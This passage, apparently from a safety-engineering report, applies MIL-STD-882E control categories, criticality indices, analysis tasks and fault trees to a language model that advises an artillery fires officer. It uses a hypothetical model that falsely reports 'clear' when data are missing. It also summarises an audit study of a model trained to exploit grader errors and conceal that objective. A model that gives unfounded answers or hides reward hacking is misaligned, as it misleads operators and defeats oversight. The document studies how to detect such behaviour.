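For software, after identifying a hazard and rating its severity, an analyst chooses one of five control categories and combines it with the severity to get the software criticality index. The categories came unchanged from a 2010 joint handbook (Smith, 2012, *Software System Safety Process in 882E*).

| Control category | Software that controls hardware | Software that informs people |
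|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | Nothing can detect an error and intervene before the mishap | Not mentioned |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | The operator must immediately take a predetermined action, and a software error will allow the mishap |
| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and each defined hazardous condition has redundant, independent safeguards | The information is safety-critical, and each hazardous condition has several independent safeguards |
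| 4: Influential | Not mentioned | The information is safety-related, and avoiding a mishap doesn't require operator action |
| 5: No safety impact | The software has no control over safety-significant hardware | The software neither provides nor transports safety-significant information |

The next table gives the index for each combination. A lower number means more work, from analysis of the code itself at index 1 to safety-specific testing alone at index 4.

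| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

### Three ways to classify the fires officer's system

The severity is Catastrophic in every version of the example, so the index depends only on the control category. Three categories are plausible, depending on what surrounds the model.

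In this example, the model falls in control category 2 and has a criticality index of 1. A platoon under attack calls for artillery, and the officer has 40 seconds to decide. The officer's only information about where other friendly troops are comes from the model's screen. The officer's predetermined action is to withhold fire unless the screen shows "clear", so a false "clear" allows artillery to hit friendly troops.

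*Category 3, index 2.* The strike is planned for the next morning. Besides the model's answer, the officer can consult a liaison from the neighboring unit who knows where its patrols are. Ordinary code also blocks the word "clear" when the newest report is too old. Either the liaison or the code could stop the error without the model's help.

*Category 4, index 3.* The guns can't fire until a separate system confirms that the area is empty. The model's answer helps the officer plan, but preventing a death doesn't depend on anyone catching a false "clear".

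Giving only advice is not enough to put the model in category 4, though a contractor who wanted less work might argue that it is. Category 4 requires that no operator action be needed to avoid a mishap. In the example as it stands, troops may die unless the officer notices the false clearance, and noticing it counts as an operator action.

The choice between categories 2 and 3 depends on whether the officer's check is independent and timely. A check isn't independent if it fails for the same reason as the model. When a unit's radio goes silent, a second map that uses the same position feed will show the area as empty, just as it would if no unit were there. The check also isn't independent if the officer judges the age of the data by a time the model supplies. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, in which an AI-enabled workflow narrows a commander's options before the commander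 knows there was a choice to make. Even an independent check is useless if it takes five minutes and the officer has 40 seconds. The same system could therefore belong in category 3 for planned strikes and category 2 for urgent ones, and a cautious analyst would use category 2 for both.

The standard describes the degree of control as control "over the hardware", but a language model may control nothing except text. Category 1 (Autonomous) doesn't mention information, so on a literal reading a model that only gives advice can never be Autonomous, even if the officer approves everything it recommends. Placing the model in category 2 instead lowers the required work from index 1 to index 2 when the outcome is Critical. It makes no difference when the outcome is Catastrophic, because both categories then lead to index 1.

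The other difficulty is the phrase "safety-related" in category 4. The department reserves that term for things whose worst mishap is Marginal or Negligible. Information that could get someone killed is safety-critical, so on a strict reading it can't be in category 4. Software that only informs people could then never get the index 3 in the Catastrophic column. Nagy and Sivapragasam appear to read it this way, since they call category 3 the safest possible for software that provides safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. The matrix does contain that index 3, though, so the drafters may have used the term loosely. The strict reading is safer because it requires more work.

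### How often people catch wrong advice

In the invented example, the officer misses 10% of the false clearances. Arnold puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications between 0.1% and 10%, so the example is at the pessimistic end. Experiments suggest that even 10% may be too optimistic.

The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

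| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who did best, gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. If the fires officers did only as well, they would miss about 164 of the fleet's 300 false clearances a year instead of 30.

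These percentages don't transfer directly. The suggestions were simulated, and 30% of those in the main set were wrong. An officer would see a false clearance only about once every four months, among thousands of sound answers, and would presumably be less alert to it. On the other hand, reading a mammogram is difficult, while a missing position report could be easy to spot if the screen showed it.

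The tendency to rely too much on automated output is called *automation bias*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, discusses a strict measure that counts the cases in which someone abandons a correct initial judgment because of the system's wrong output. That measure would miss much of the danger here, because the officer often has no initial judgment about whether the area is clear and asks the system for that reason.

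Users also defer more to an AI system when its output is difficult to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. To verify a "clear", the officer may have to reach a unit whose radio is silent. Time pressure probably makes checking even less likely. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted information that reaches them rapidly.

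Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no evidence tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three studies under similar conditions did find some bias, but their evidence was much weaker. A fires officer is an expert with a great deal at stake, but the radiologists were also experts with a great deal at stake in their own field.

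In May 2025, researchers gave 236 West Point cadets a hypothetical target-identification task and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were reluctant to follow the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage.

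An officer who is reluctant to trust the model won't necessarily catch its errors. An officer who distrusts every answer may double-check a false "clear", but may also ignore a correct "not clear". In the Israeli experiments, features that explained the algorithm's output reduced the reluctance. The medical education review found that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Adding explanations to the fires officer's screen might therefore weaken the check.

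There is less evidence on language models. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased responses markedly reduced the gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. No single percentage will therefore suit every program. The best way to measure how often the officers miss false clearances would be to slip some into realistic exercises and count how many get through.

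A low miss rate wouldn't by itself justify category 3, which requires several independent safeguards, because one officer, no matter how careful, counts as at most one safeguard.

### A model that acts through tools

Many language models now work as *agents*, carrying out tasks with other software instead of only answering questions. If the fires model gets permission to edit the store of reports and send orders to the guns, the analyst has to classify each function separately. In the invented table below, every function could contribute to a death.

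| Function | What can intervene | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the officer | The officer, perhaps with other safeguards | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Draft a fire order for the officer to send | The officer and several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 |
| Send a fire order that an independent safety system has time to stop | The safety system | 2 | 1 |
| Send a fire order that nothing can stop | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
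| Delete old position reports | Nothing, unless someone reviews the deletions | Unclear, but best treated as 1 | 1 |

The last row fits the categories badly because deleting a report neither controls hardware nor informs anybody. But category 5 would be wrong, because the deletion changes safety-significant data that later answers depend on. The department's general definition of a control category helps more than the category descriptions because it refers to a function's autonomy and authority "in context with its system behavior" and doesn't mention hardware.

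Agents also have trouble meeting the conditions for the less demanding categories. Category 2 assumes "predetermined" detection and intervention, and category 3 requires safeguards for each *defined* hazardous condition. An agent may combine its tools in a way that nobody defined, so an analyst should probably classify it by what its permissions allow rather than by the job it was bought for. Removing an agent's permission to send orders would change its category, but telling it in the prompt not to send them wouldn't, because the model may not follow the instruction.

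*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, has a finer scale for degree of control, with six levels for AI systems. They run from human augmentation (1A) and assistance with decisions (1B), through two levels of human-AI teaming (2A and 2B), to decisions that a person can override (3A) and decisions that nobody can override (3B). The original fires model is at level 1B, and an agent that sends its own orders is at 3A or 3B. The office expected to see systems up to level 3A. It had also begun to update its software safety regulation for AI, including the criteria for severity and control authority.

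### The Navy proposal to lower autonomy

Index 1, the most demanding index, requires analysis of the code. Nagy and Sivapragasam, the Navy team with the package-delivering robots, argued that a full analysis would probably be impossible for a machine-learning function. They proposed changing the system around the function so that the function qualifies for category 3. With a Catastrophic hazard, this moves the function from index 1 to index 2, which doesn't require code analysis.

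Once the hazard analysis has identified a safety-significant function, the team asks whether it needs machine learning or whether traditional code would be enough. If it needs machine learning, the team documents whether a person or conventional hardware or software could provide "checks and balances". If nothing can, the team records the limits on how the function may operate. The record includes the technique's weaknesses and expected success rate, where the training data came from, and whether outsiders will review the data and validate the results. A program that buys a commercial language model would probably struggle to provide the details about training data.

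If the added safeguards are real, the proposal makes the system safer, because more checks have to fail before a false "clear" leads anyone to fire. It may still look like a way to get rid of an awkward requirement by reclassifying the software, since the model is no easier to understand in category 3 than in category 2.

Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest asking whether a human operator could be added to the loop. This is often the cheapest safeguard, but given the evidence on automation bias, it may also be the weakest. In the fires officer's system, the age check in ordinary code would be a better choice, because it works the same way on every query and engineers can analyze it fully. Nagy and Sivapragasam also point out that category 3 is harder to reach with AI, since the AI may be the only part of a system that reviews the data. The fires model, for example, is the only component that merges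 all the position reports.

The proposal would save no work at Arnold. The center keeps the standard's index numbers but has only three sets of software tasks. It treats software risks at the standard's Serious level, which is linked to index 2, as High, so software at index 2 seems to need code analysis there too.

### The same index for an honest and a dishonest model

Suppose a program office is choosing between two models for the fires officer's system. When data are missing, one model always reports it, and the other answers "clear" 3% of the time. The severity is Catastrophic for both, and both would have the same role in the system, with the same officer and safeguards. If that role falls in category 2, both models get index 1, as would a model that answered "clear" every time data were missing.

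This would be a serious flaw if the index were meant to show how dangerous a model is, but the standard describes the matrix as "not an assessment of risk", despite its resemblance to the risk matrix. The appendix adds that the matrix does not consider how likely a software-caused mishap is. A low index number means that the program must put more effort into analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable.

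A model's reputation for honesty does not lead to a less demanding index, because the program has to decide how closely to examine a model before it knows what the examination will find. If it did, the models people already trusted would get the least testing, and a rare tendency to answer "clear" without data would be more likely to go unnoticed.

The defense has a limit, because the index does determine the risk level when a program skips the required work. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the program must document the software's contribution to risk as High, whether the model is honest or dishonest. The two models can receive different ratings only if the program completes the tasks and the results show a difference between them.

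## What the required software analysis can mean for a trained model

A program can tell the honest model from the dishonest one only if the required tasks examine something that differs between them. The Department of Defense sets a minimum level of rigor for each software criticality index.

| Criticality index | Analysis | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific |
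| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety | None |

The standard's table is too brief to work from, even for ordinary software. A briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association pointed out that the table has no details on the individual tasks or the evidence they should produce. The armed services' software safety authorities, who work together as JS-SSA, wrote a guide to fill the gap, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). The guide expands the table into dozens of tasks and lists who performs each one, at which indices it applies and what documents should result.

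### Careful work in place of a failure probability

Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails by running many identical relays until they wear out. Code doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard adds that most software serves a single application, so it has no useful history of failures.

The department therefore relies on careful analysis and testing, rather than a failure probability, to give engineers sufficient confidence that a function will perform as required. Khlaaf calls the general practice "production excellence". In some civil standards, the required techniques depend on a safety integrity level, which corresponds to a target probability of failure on demand. The criticality index doesn't correspond to a target probability, so completing every task for index 1 doesn't justify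 a claim that the software fails only once in a million uses.

This approach assumes that engineers can learn how software will behave by examining how it was built. With ordinary code, they largely can. For example, a programmer writes a rule that the screen must show "no current data" when the newest report is more than 30 minutes old, a reviewer reads the rule, and a tester tries it. The assumption is less true of machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data essentially determine a learned component's behavior, as instructions do for a classical program.

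Khlaaf gives two limits on applying software assurance to AI. First, it is hard to set a tolerable level of risk, because models fail in novel and variable ways that nobody can quantify the way engineers have quantified failures in control systems. Second, static analysis (examining code without running it), formal verification (proving mathematically that code meets its specification) and comprehensive testing don't transfer to machine-learning models.

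The argument about quantifying failures is weaker for a tendency already named, because testers can count false clearances. The argument about techniques is harder to answer. Khlaaf adds that better formal methods wouldn't be enough, because a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

Suppose a contractor trains the fires model twice with the same code and settings, but the second set of training data includes a few hundred old reports in which a clerk filled a gap with the last known answer. The first model may learn to report gaps and the second to guess. A reviewer who looked only at the training code would find no difference between them.

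### Finding an equivalent for each task

When planning their research, Nagy and Sivapragasam asked what architecture, design or code analysis means for a neural network whose own developer has a limited understanding of how it works. The table below gives one possible answer for the fires officer's system.

| Task | Nearest equivalent | What it could reveal about the false "clear" |
|---|---|---|
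| Requirements analysis | The program's specification and the developer's published rules for the model | Whether anybody has ruled it out |
| Architecture analysis | The feeds, the store of reports, the screen and any checks around the model | Whether the model can see the age of the data, and whether anything would stop a false answer |
| Design analysis | The training data and training method | Why the model might have the tendency |
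| Code analysis | The weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Part of the mechanism, at best |
| Safety-specific testing | Queries with missing or stale data | Whether the model does it, and how often |

### Requirements and architecture

JS-SSA regard unclear, incorrect or missing requirements as the primary cause of software defects. Their guide separates requirements that contribute to risk from those that reduce it. "Tell the officer whether the area is clear" contributes to risk, and "announce any gap in the position data" reduces it. Analysts trace each requirement to a hazard and choose a way to verify it. They can do this without knowing how the model works internally, and they would probably notice if the specification allowed only two answers, "clear" and "not clear".

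The developer's own rules are another source. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave, including being candid about uncertainty. An analyst could use such a document to show that a false "clear" departs from what the developer wanted. The document wouldn't show that the model follows the rule, because a model could answer "clear" in 3% of the relevant cases even though its developer forbids it. The developer may also train a separate version for government customers, which the public rules might not cover.

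Architecture analysis is more informative if it covers the whole system, from the radios to the screen, because the layers of the neural network reveal almost nothing about when the model will output "clear". Suppose the software that collects the reports removes their time stamps to save space. The model then has no way to detect that a report is stale, and its false "clear" reflects missing information more than a disposition. Restoring the time stamps might help, but retraining the model wouldn't.

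The ordinary code around a model should get the full traditional software analysis. Khlaaf cites research in which a coding error produced a value that was "not a number" and caused uncontrolled acceleration. A similar fault could make the fires officer's system display an old answer under a new query, even if the model is honest.

### Training data and weights

For design analysis, Khlaaf suggests extending formal methods to data lineage, the record of where data came from and what happened to them. Green lists causes that an analyst could look for, including wrong labels, data sets that lack unusual scenarios, and training that optimizes for the wrong goal. For the fires model, the analyst might search for training examples in which a confident answer follows an empty data field, and check whether the people or programs that graded the model's answers scored a plain "clear" higher than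 an admission of ignorance. Either finding would make it more plausible that the model had the disposition, but wouldn't prove it. Finding neither wouldn't rule it out, because models generalize from their examples in ways that are hard to predict.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much it can help to have a model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated graders used in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model queries, did not. An accidental tendency in a commercial model might be harder to find, because the researchers planted this objective deliberately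 and the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious.

Code analysis is the most difficult task to carry over. JS-SSA suggests that the reviewer ask whether the programmers interpreted the requirements correctly, whether the code accounts for abnormal inputs, and whether it contains any unintended functionality. These are good questions to ask about the fires model, but the reviewer would be looking at billions of numbers, none of them labeled with the behavior it affects, such as what the model does when a radio is silent.

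Five of the guide's design, coding and test tasks apply only at index 1, and each assumes software that people can read:

- follow every safety-related path through the software to confirm that it leads to the desired outcome
- verify that every variable and functional statement in safety-critical modules has a predefined behavior
- walk through the safety-critical code in detail
- inspect the code for anything that could contribute to a fault
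- write tests that achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which shows that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself

The coverage task is the most misleading for a language model because a program could complete it and learn almost nothing. The software that runs a model performs largely the same arithmetic for every query, and the differences in behavior come from the weights. A few questions about the mess-hall menu might therefore exercise most of the code without revealing anything about missing position reports.

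Nagy and Sivapragasam's doubts about analyzing trained systems now look too pessimistic. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, have traced some behaviors to internal mechanisms. One of these behaviors is closely related to the false "clear". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a default mechanism for declining to answer, which other parts of the model switched off in response to a familiar name. If the name was familiar but the model had little information about the person, the mechanism could switch off by mistake, and the model gave a made-up answer.

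An analyst who found a similar mechanism in the fires model would know something about why it outputs "clear" without data, and perhaps when. But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, whereas a conventional code review can cover every line. Interpretability can support an analyst's existing suspicion, but it can't yet show that a model contains no unintended functionality, which is the purpose of the code analysis for index 1.

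### Testing for missing data

The guide's testing tasks carry over best to a trained model. At indices 1 and 2, testers must check how the software responds to abnormal, out-of-range and invalid inputs, and to failures in incoming messages. A silent radio is one such failure, so a competent tester should try an empty position feed even if nobody suspects the disposition. JS-SSA also want tests to show that the software detects faults and reports them to whoever must respond, which the fires model sometimes fails to do.

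Software testers often run a case once and record a pass or a fail. The fires model would pass a single test with missing data 97% of the time, and there is about a 5% chance that even 100 independent tries would produce no false "clear". The guide's task list doesn't specify how many times to repeat each case, so the program needs to.

Two other tasks are awkward because a model doesn't divide into parts. At indices 1 and 2, designers must separate the most critical functions from the less critical ones, but a language model that answers questions about both target areas and supply forms uses the same weights for both. At indices 1 to 3, a change to a safety-significant function requires complete retesting of that function and any less critical software that isn't separate from it. Every new version of the model would therefore need a full set of tests, and a program that has 30 days to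 adopt a new model would have to automate most of them.

### Buying a model off the shelf

A program office that buys a commercial model usually has the same access as the team that failed to find the hidden objective. It can query the model, but the developer keeps the training data, and often the weights, as trade secrets.

The standard makes no exception for bought models, so they need the same tasks as a model that the Army trained itself. This includes commercial off-the-shelf items, which the Department of Defense defines as those that need no modification or maintenance unique to the government. For commercial items, the appendix on software does suggest input/output testing, which engineers can do without seeing inside the product. But this is one of many possible tasks it lists, and it doesn't state that such testing can replace design or code analysis.

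The program has the most leverage before it signs the contract. If the contract includes Task 101, the contractor must pass safety requirements on to subcontractors, vendors and suppliers, including requirements for verification data. JS-SSA warn that developers have no contractual basis for doing the work if the statement of work leaves it out. In the contract, the program could ask for a description of how the developer trained the model to handle missing information, the results of any internal audits, and advance notice of changes to the model.

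Under the standard, the government receives rights to the data in the hazard tracking system and to studies and test data that the contractor generates for the government under the contract. A developer who trained the model two years before the contract could reasonably argue that these rights don't cover the training records.

As a compromise, an outside team could inspect the training data and weights at the developer's premises and report only its findings. This would protect the developer's secrets, but the program office would have to trust findings it could not check. Such a team would fit the guide, which already lists independent reviews of the requirements, design and code that a customer can order.

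### Attempts to adapt the tasks to AI

Programs may adapt the joint guide's task list if the buyer and the developer both approve. JS-SSA recommend changing the indices at which a task applies, and rewording the task only as a last resort. That advice makes sense for ordinary code, where the wording reflects long experience, but for a language model, rewording should come first. Dropping "walk through the safety-critical code" from index 1 would leave nothing in its place, whereas rewording it as "examine the model's internal mechanisms for the behavior in question" would at least keep the task's purpose.

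The Navy has gone furthest in writing new tasks. Green describes 14 tasks by Bruce Nagy, one of the engineers behind the package-delivery robots. The tasks cover five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. In each task, developers answer questions about the safety and reliability of the AI function. The number of tasks that apply depends on how much confidence the program needs. A program office would have to adapt the questions for a language model, and many of the answers would have to come from the model's developer.

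The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has taken a broader approach. According to Mutuel, its safety office planned to adapt the level of rigor for AI, along with the way engineers assess defects and work out the software's contribution to risk. Mutuel identifies seven areas of concern in the life of an AI system:

- the definition of safety data, and the hazards in those data
- requirements for training that covers safety
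- limits on pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller
- independence between training and testing
- the completeness of validation
- the conditions in which the system will operate
- a way to feed what happens in service back into risk management

A program that buys its model can do little about the first four, apart from keeping its own test data secret from the developer, but it can do a lot about the other three. For the fires officer's system, it could validate the answers with real gaps in coverage, forbid use where radios often fail, and make sure that reports of false clearances reach the program office.

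The Army office also runs STPA, a hazard analysis method, alongside the standard's eight elements. STPA produces scenarios, which the office uses to derive requirements and test cases. When the office tried this on a group of future aircraft and the systems around them, it found missing interfaces and generated tests that served several disciplines. For the fires model, the same process could turn the scenario "a unit's radio is silent" into a test with an empty feed. This would improve the testing but wouldn't analyze the weights, and Mutuel describes such methods as a possible approach but "not a complete solution".

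These efforts were unfinished when Green and Mutuel described them in 2023 and 2024. Until the department adopts its own AI tasks, a program can use these efforts as substitutes only if its reviewers agree.

### When the tasks are incomplete

The High rating for incomplete tasks applies only at index 1. The Department of Defense sets the level at Serious for index 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The program documents the software's contribution to risk at that level and reports it to the program manager. The manager must decide, in writing, whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that somebody can accept the risk. The rule also applies to tasks nobody specified, so a program can't avoid it by leaving them out of the contract.

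In the fires officer's system, the outcome depends on the role of the model.

| Role of the model | Index | Work most likely to be missing | Contribution to risk if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's only source for urgent strikes (category 2) | 1 | Code analysis, and design analysis if the developer withholds training data | High |
| One source for planned strikes, with several independent safeguards (category 3) | 2 | Design analysis | Serious |
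| A planning aid, with a separate system that must confirm the area is empty (category 4) | 3 | None, if the program does the work | Not applicable |

The middle row is open to argument. The index applies to the function that produces "clear", and most of that function's behavior comes from training, so a design analysis that omits the training misses most of the design. But the standard doesn't explicitly forbid a contractor from treating the model as a sealed component, analyzing the design of everything around it, and calling the design analysis complete.

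In the top row, the manager has less choice than it seems. The program can pay for tests it has skipped, but no amount of money can currently buy a complete code analysis of a large language model. The manager can ask for acceptance of a High risk, or change the system so that the model has less control.

There is a good case for the rule. It puts the burden of proof on the program, so a model that nobody can inspect isn't presumed safe. The risk matrix also assigns High to a Catastrophic mishap whose probability is Occasional or higher, which is a cautious assumption when the true probability is unknown. And because the users' representative must concur, the people the shells might hit have a say.

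But code analysis would be incomplete for every large language model. Suppose one program tests its model 10,000 times with missing data and sees no false clearances, while another does no testing at all. Both have to document a High contribution. The honest and dishonest models again get the same rating, and a manager under pressure may wonder why the program should pay for tests that can't change it. If every such system has the same High rating, officials may also get used to signing off on it.

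Nagy and Sivapragasam anticipated something like this in a table of AI safety stakeholders. The program manager in the table is under pressure to meet a military requirement and "accepts safety risk". The warfighter assumes the system is safe and doesn't know about the missing rigor.

The rule is therefore a sound default for a single program, but it could become a routine waiver if the department applies it to every language model without defining substitutes for code analysis. JS-SSA advise programs to reassess an accepted risk at the next contract and to consider adding the shortfall to the program's main list of risks, which offers some protection. Documenting each missing task separately, with the reason and any substitute evidence, would also help officials see whether a High rating came from a well-tested model with unreadable weights or from an untested one.

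## Why a fault tree gives no probability for a disposition

Rating how dangerous a model is, and not just how much analysis is missing, requires the probability that a false "clear" would lead to deaths. Engineers traditionally estimate such probabilities with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event into combinations of simpler events. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure was a 1975 study of nuclear reactors.

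### How a fault tree works

The analyst puts the unwanted event, called the *top event*, at the top of the page. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) compares the method to Sherlock Holmes's, because the analyst supposes that the system has already failed in a certain way and reasons back to the causes. The analyst stops at *basic events*, which are simple enough to have failure data of their own.

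Gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it does. For two independent events with probabilities *a* and *b*, its probability is *a* + *b* − *ab*, which the analyst can approximate as *a* + *b* when both are small.

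The soldier's radio can serve as an example, with invented numbers. In a year of use, a dent shorts a cell in 2 of every 1,000 radios, and a charger overcharges a cell in 3 of every 1,000. Either can overheat the cell, so an OR gate adds their probabilities, giving 0.002 + 0.003 = 0.005. The cutoff circuit fails 1 time in 100 when a cell overheats. A fire needs both an overheated cell and a failed circuit, so an AND gate multiplies the probabilities, giving 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or one fire in 20,000 radio-years.

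*An introduction to fault tree analysis* uses the term *minimal cut sets* for the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. In this tree, they are a dent with a failed circuit and an overcharge with a failed circuit. Because both include the failed circuit, making the circuit a tenth as likely to fail would prevent 90% of fires, while a perfect charger would prevent only 60%.

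All of this depends on knowing how parts fail. In a related kind of analysis, NASA considers two amplifiers that run in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. An analyst who assumes that any failure disables the pair calculates a 2 in 1,000 chance of losing both. But experience with that type of amplifier shows that 90% of failures leave an open circuit, which the other amplifier can cover. Excluding those failures lowers the result to 2 in 10,000.

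### The tree for the fires officer's system

For the fires officer's system, the top event is a strike that kills friendly troops after a false "clear". The AND gate below it has four inputs: position data are missing or stale, the model answers "clear" anyway, the officer misses the error, and the strike kills troops who were in the area. The first input has its own OR gate, since a silent radio, a broken network link or a delayed feed could each cause it.

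NASA treats a sequence like this as an AND gate in which each probability is conditional on the earlier events. The officer's probability must therefore be the share of *false clearances* that the officer misses, which may differ from the share of all errors that the officer misses.

| Branch | Invented figure | Possible source of a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position data are missing or stale | 1% of queries | Logs from the radios and data feeds |
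| The model answers "clear" | 3%, but unknown until somebody tests the model | No operating records before the model enters service |
| The officer misses the error | 10% | Exercises, and records from earlier fires systems |
| The strike kills friendly troops | 1% | Strike records, compared with where troops turned out to be |

Three of the branches describe radios, officers and battlefields, which change slowly enough for old records to be useful. The model's branch describes one version of one model. The program could log the model's answers in service, but an official has to accept the risk before the system exposes anybody to it. A newer version may also replace the model before the log is long enough to be useful. The officer's figure isn't fully independent of the model either, because the same officer may miss more errors when a model sounds more certain.

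### Random and systematic failure

The numbers in a hardware tree are averages over random failures, such as those from radiation damage. Software failures are systematic. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. A fresh copy of the program has the same fault, so installing one doesn't help.

Suppose ordinary code did the model's job and had a bug that made it treat any report without a time stamp as current. The code would wrongly show "clear" whenever a silent unit's last report had no time stamp. A specific condition triggers the bug, which has no failure rate of its own. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) explains that predicting software reliability amounts to predicting when such conditions will occur.

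A language model is a less clear case. The 3% resembles a random failure rate, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same query differently each time. But it is systematic in that it comes from training, every copy has it, and it will stay the same until somebody changes the model or its input.

MIL-STD-882 states in paragraph 4.4 that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", partly because software is generally specific to one application. That reason is weaker for a commercial language model, which has many customers and a long record of use. But hardly any of that record will involve silent radios near a target, so it would be of little help in estimating the probability of this disposition.

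Khlaaf concludes that fault trees and similar hardware techniques are unsuitable for AI systems, partly because measuring random failures doesn't help uncover the design problems that cause systematic ones. This conclusion is too strong if it covers the tree diagram as well as the probability calculations. Even without numbers, the fires officer's tree shows that blocking "clear" when the data are old would break the only path to the top event.

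### Setting the software to 1

An analyst who wants a number from the tree has to enter something for the model. Under the joint handbook's rule, software errors in a fault tree must have a probability of 1 if no analysis or assurance rationale supports a lower one. The analyst therefore assumes that the model answers "clear" every time data are missing:

10,000 queries × 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 expected deaths per system-year

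The standard's appendix divides the expected number of mishaps by an exposure, which here is one system in service for one year. On its example scale, a result of 0.1 or more is Frequent, so the code is 1A and the risk is High. The result only just reaches 0.1, but the risk would also be High at the next level down, Probable.

A program can argue for a lower value by citing work that the Department of Defense says may justify one, such as tracing safety-significant functions through the design, completing the level-of-rigor tasks, identifying specific ways the software could fail, and verifying that the system detects and announces faults. Each completed task can contribute a "weighted" statistical value. But the handbook's discussion of the method gives no weights, and it calls assigning probabilities to software failures "not a mature discipline". Two analysts with the same evidence could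 enter 0.5 and 0.001, and a reviewer would find little basis in the handbook for choosing between them.

The rule treats an honest model as if it always gave the false answer. It is still useful, because a tree with the software's failure probability set to 1 shows how much protection everything else provides.

### Smith's launcher

Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, used the rule in this way to check whether a program had put its software in the right control category. Smith set the software's failure probability to 1, each hardware failure to 1 in 10,000 and each operator error to 1 in 1,000, and built small trees for categories 1 to 3. Categories 4 and 5 needed no tree because, under their definitions, a software failure leads to no mishap.

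| What must fail besides the software | Probability of the top event | Control category |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 (Autonomous) |
| The operator | 1 in 1,000 | 2 (Semi-autonomous) |
| Two independent mechanisms | 1 in 100 million | 2 or 3, depending on the tree |
| Three independent mechanisms | 1 in a trillion | 3 (Redundant fault tolerant) |

Smith then tried the method on a larger tree for a fictitious launching system, with "inadvertent launch" as the top event. When Smith set both software and firmware to 1, the probability of a launch was 1.01 in a million, which put the software in category 2. Lowering the software's figure to 0.1, with the firmware still at 1, reduced the probability to 3.77 in a trillion and moved the software to category 3.

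A tenfold improvement in the software thus made an accidental launch about 270,000 times less likely. That can happen only if the tree multiplies the probabilities of several software failures together, as though the failures were independent. This might be defensible for separate pieces of code written by separate teams, but not if one language model performed all those functions.

The result also depends on the assumed operator. A matching tree for the fires officer's system, with only the model and the officer, would give 0.1 instead of 0.001, because the officer misses 10% of the false clearances. In that range, Smith calls for further analysis to decide between categories 1 and 2. Smith also left out software interlocks, so the case study does not show how to model the age check.

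### No broken part, and no fixed rate

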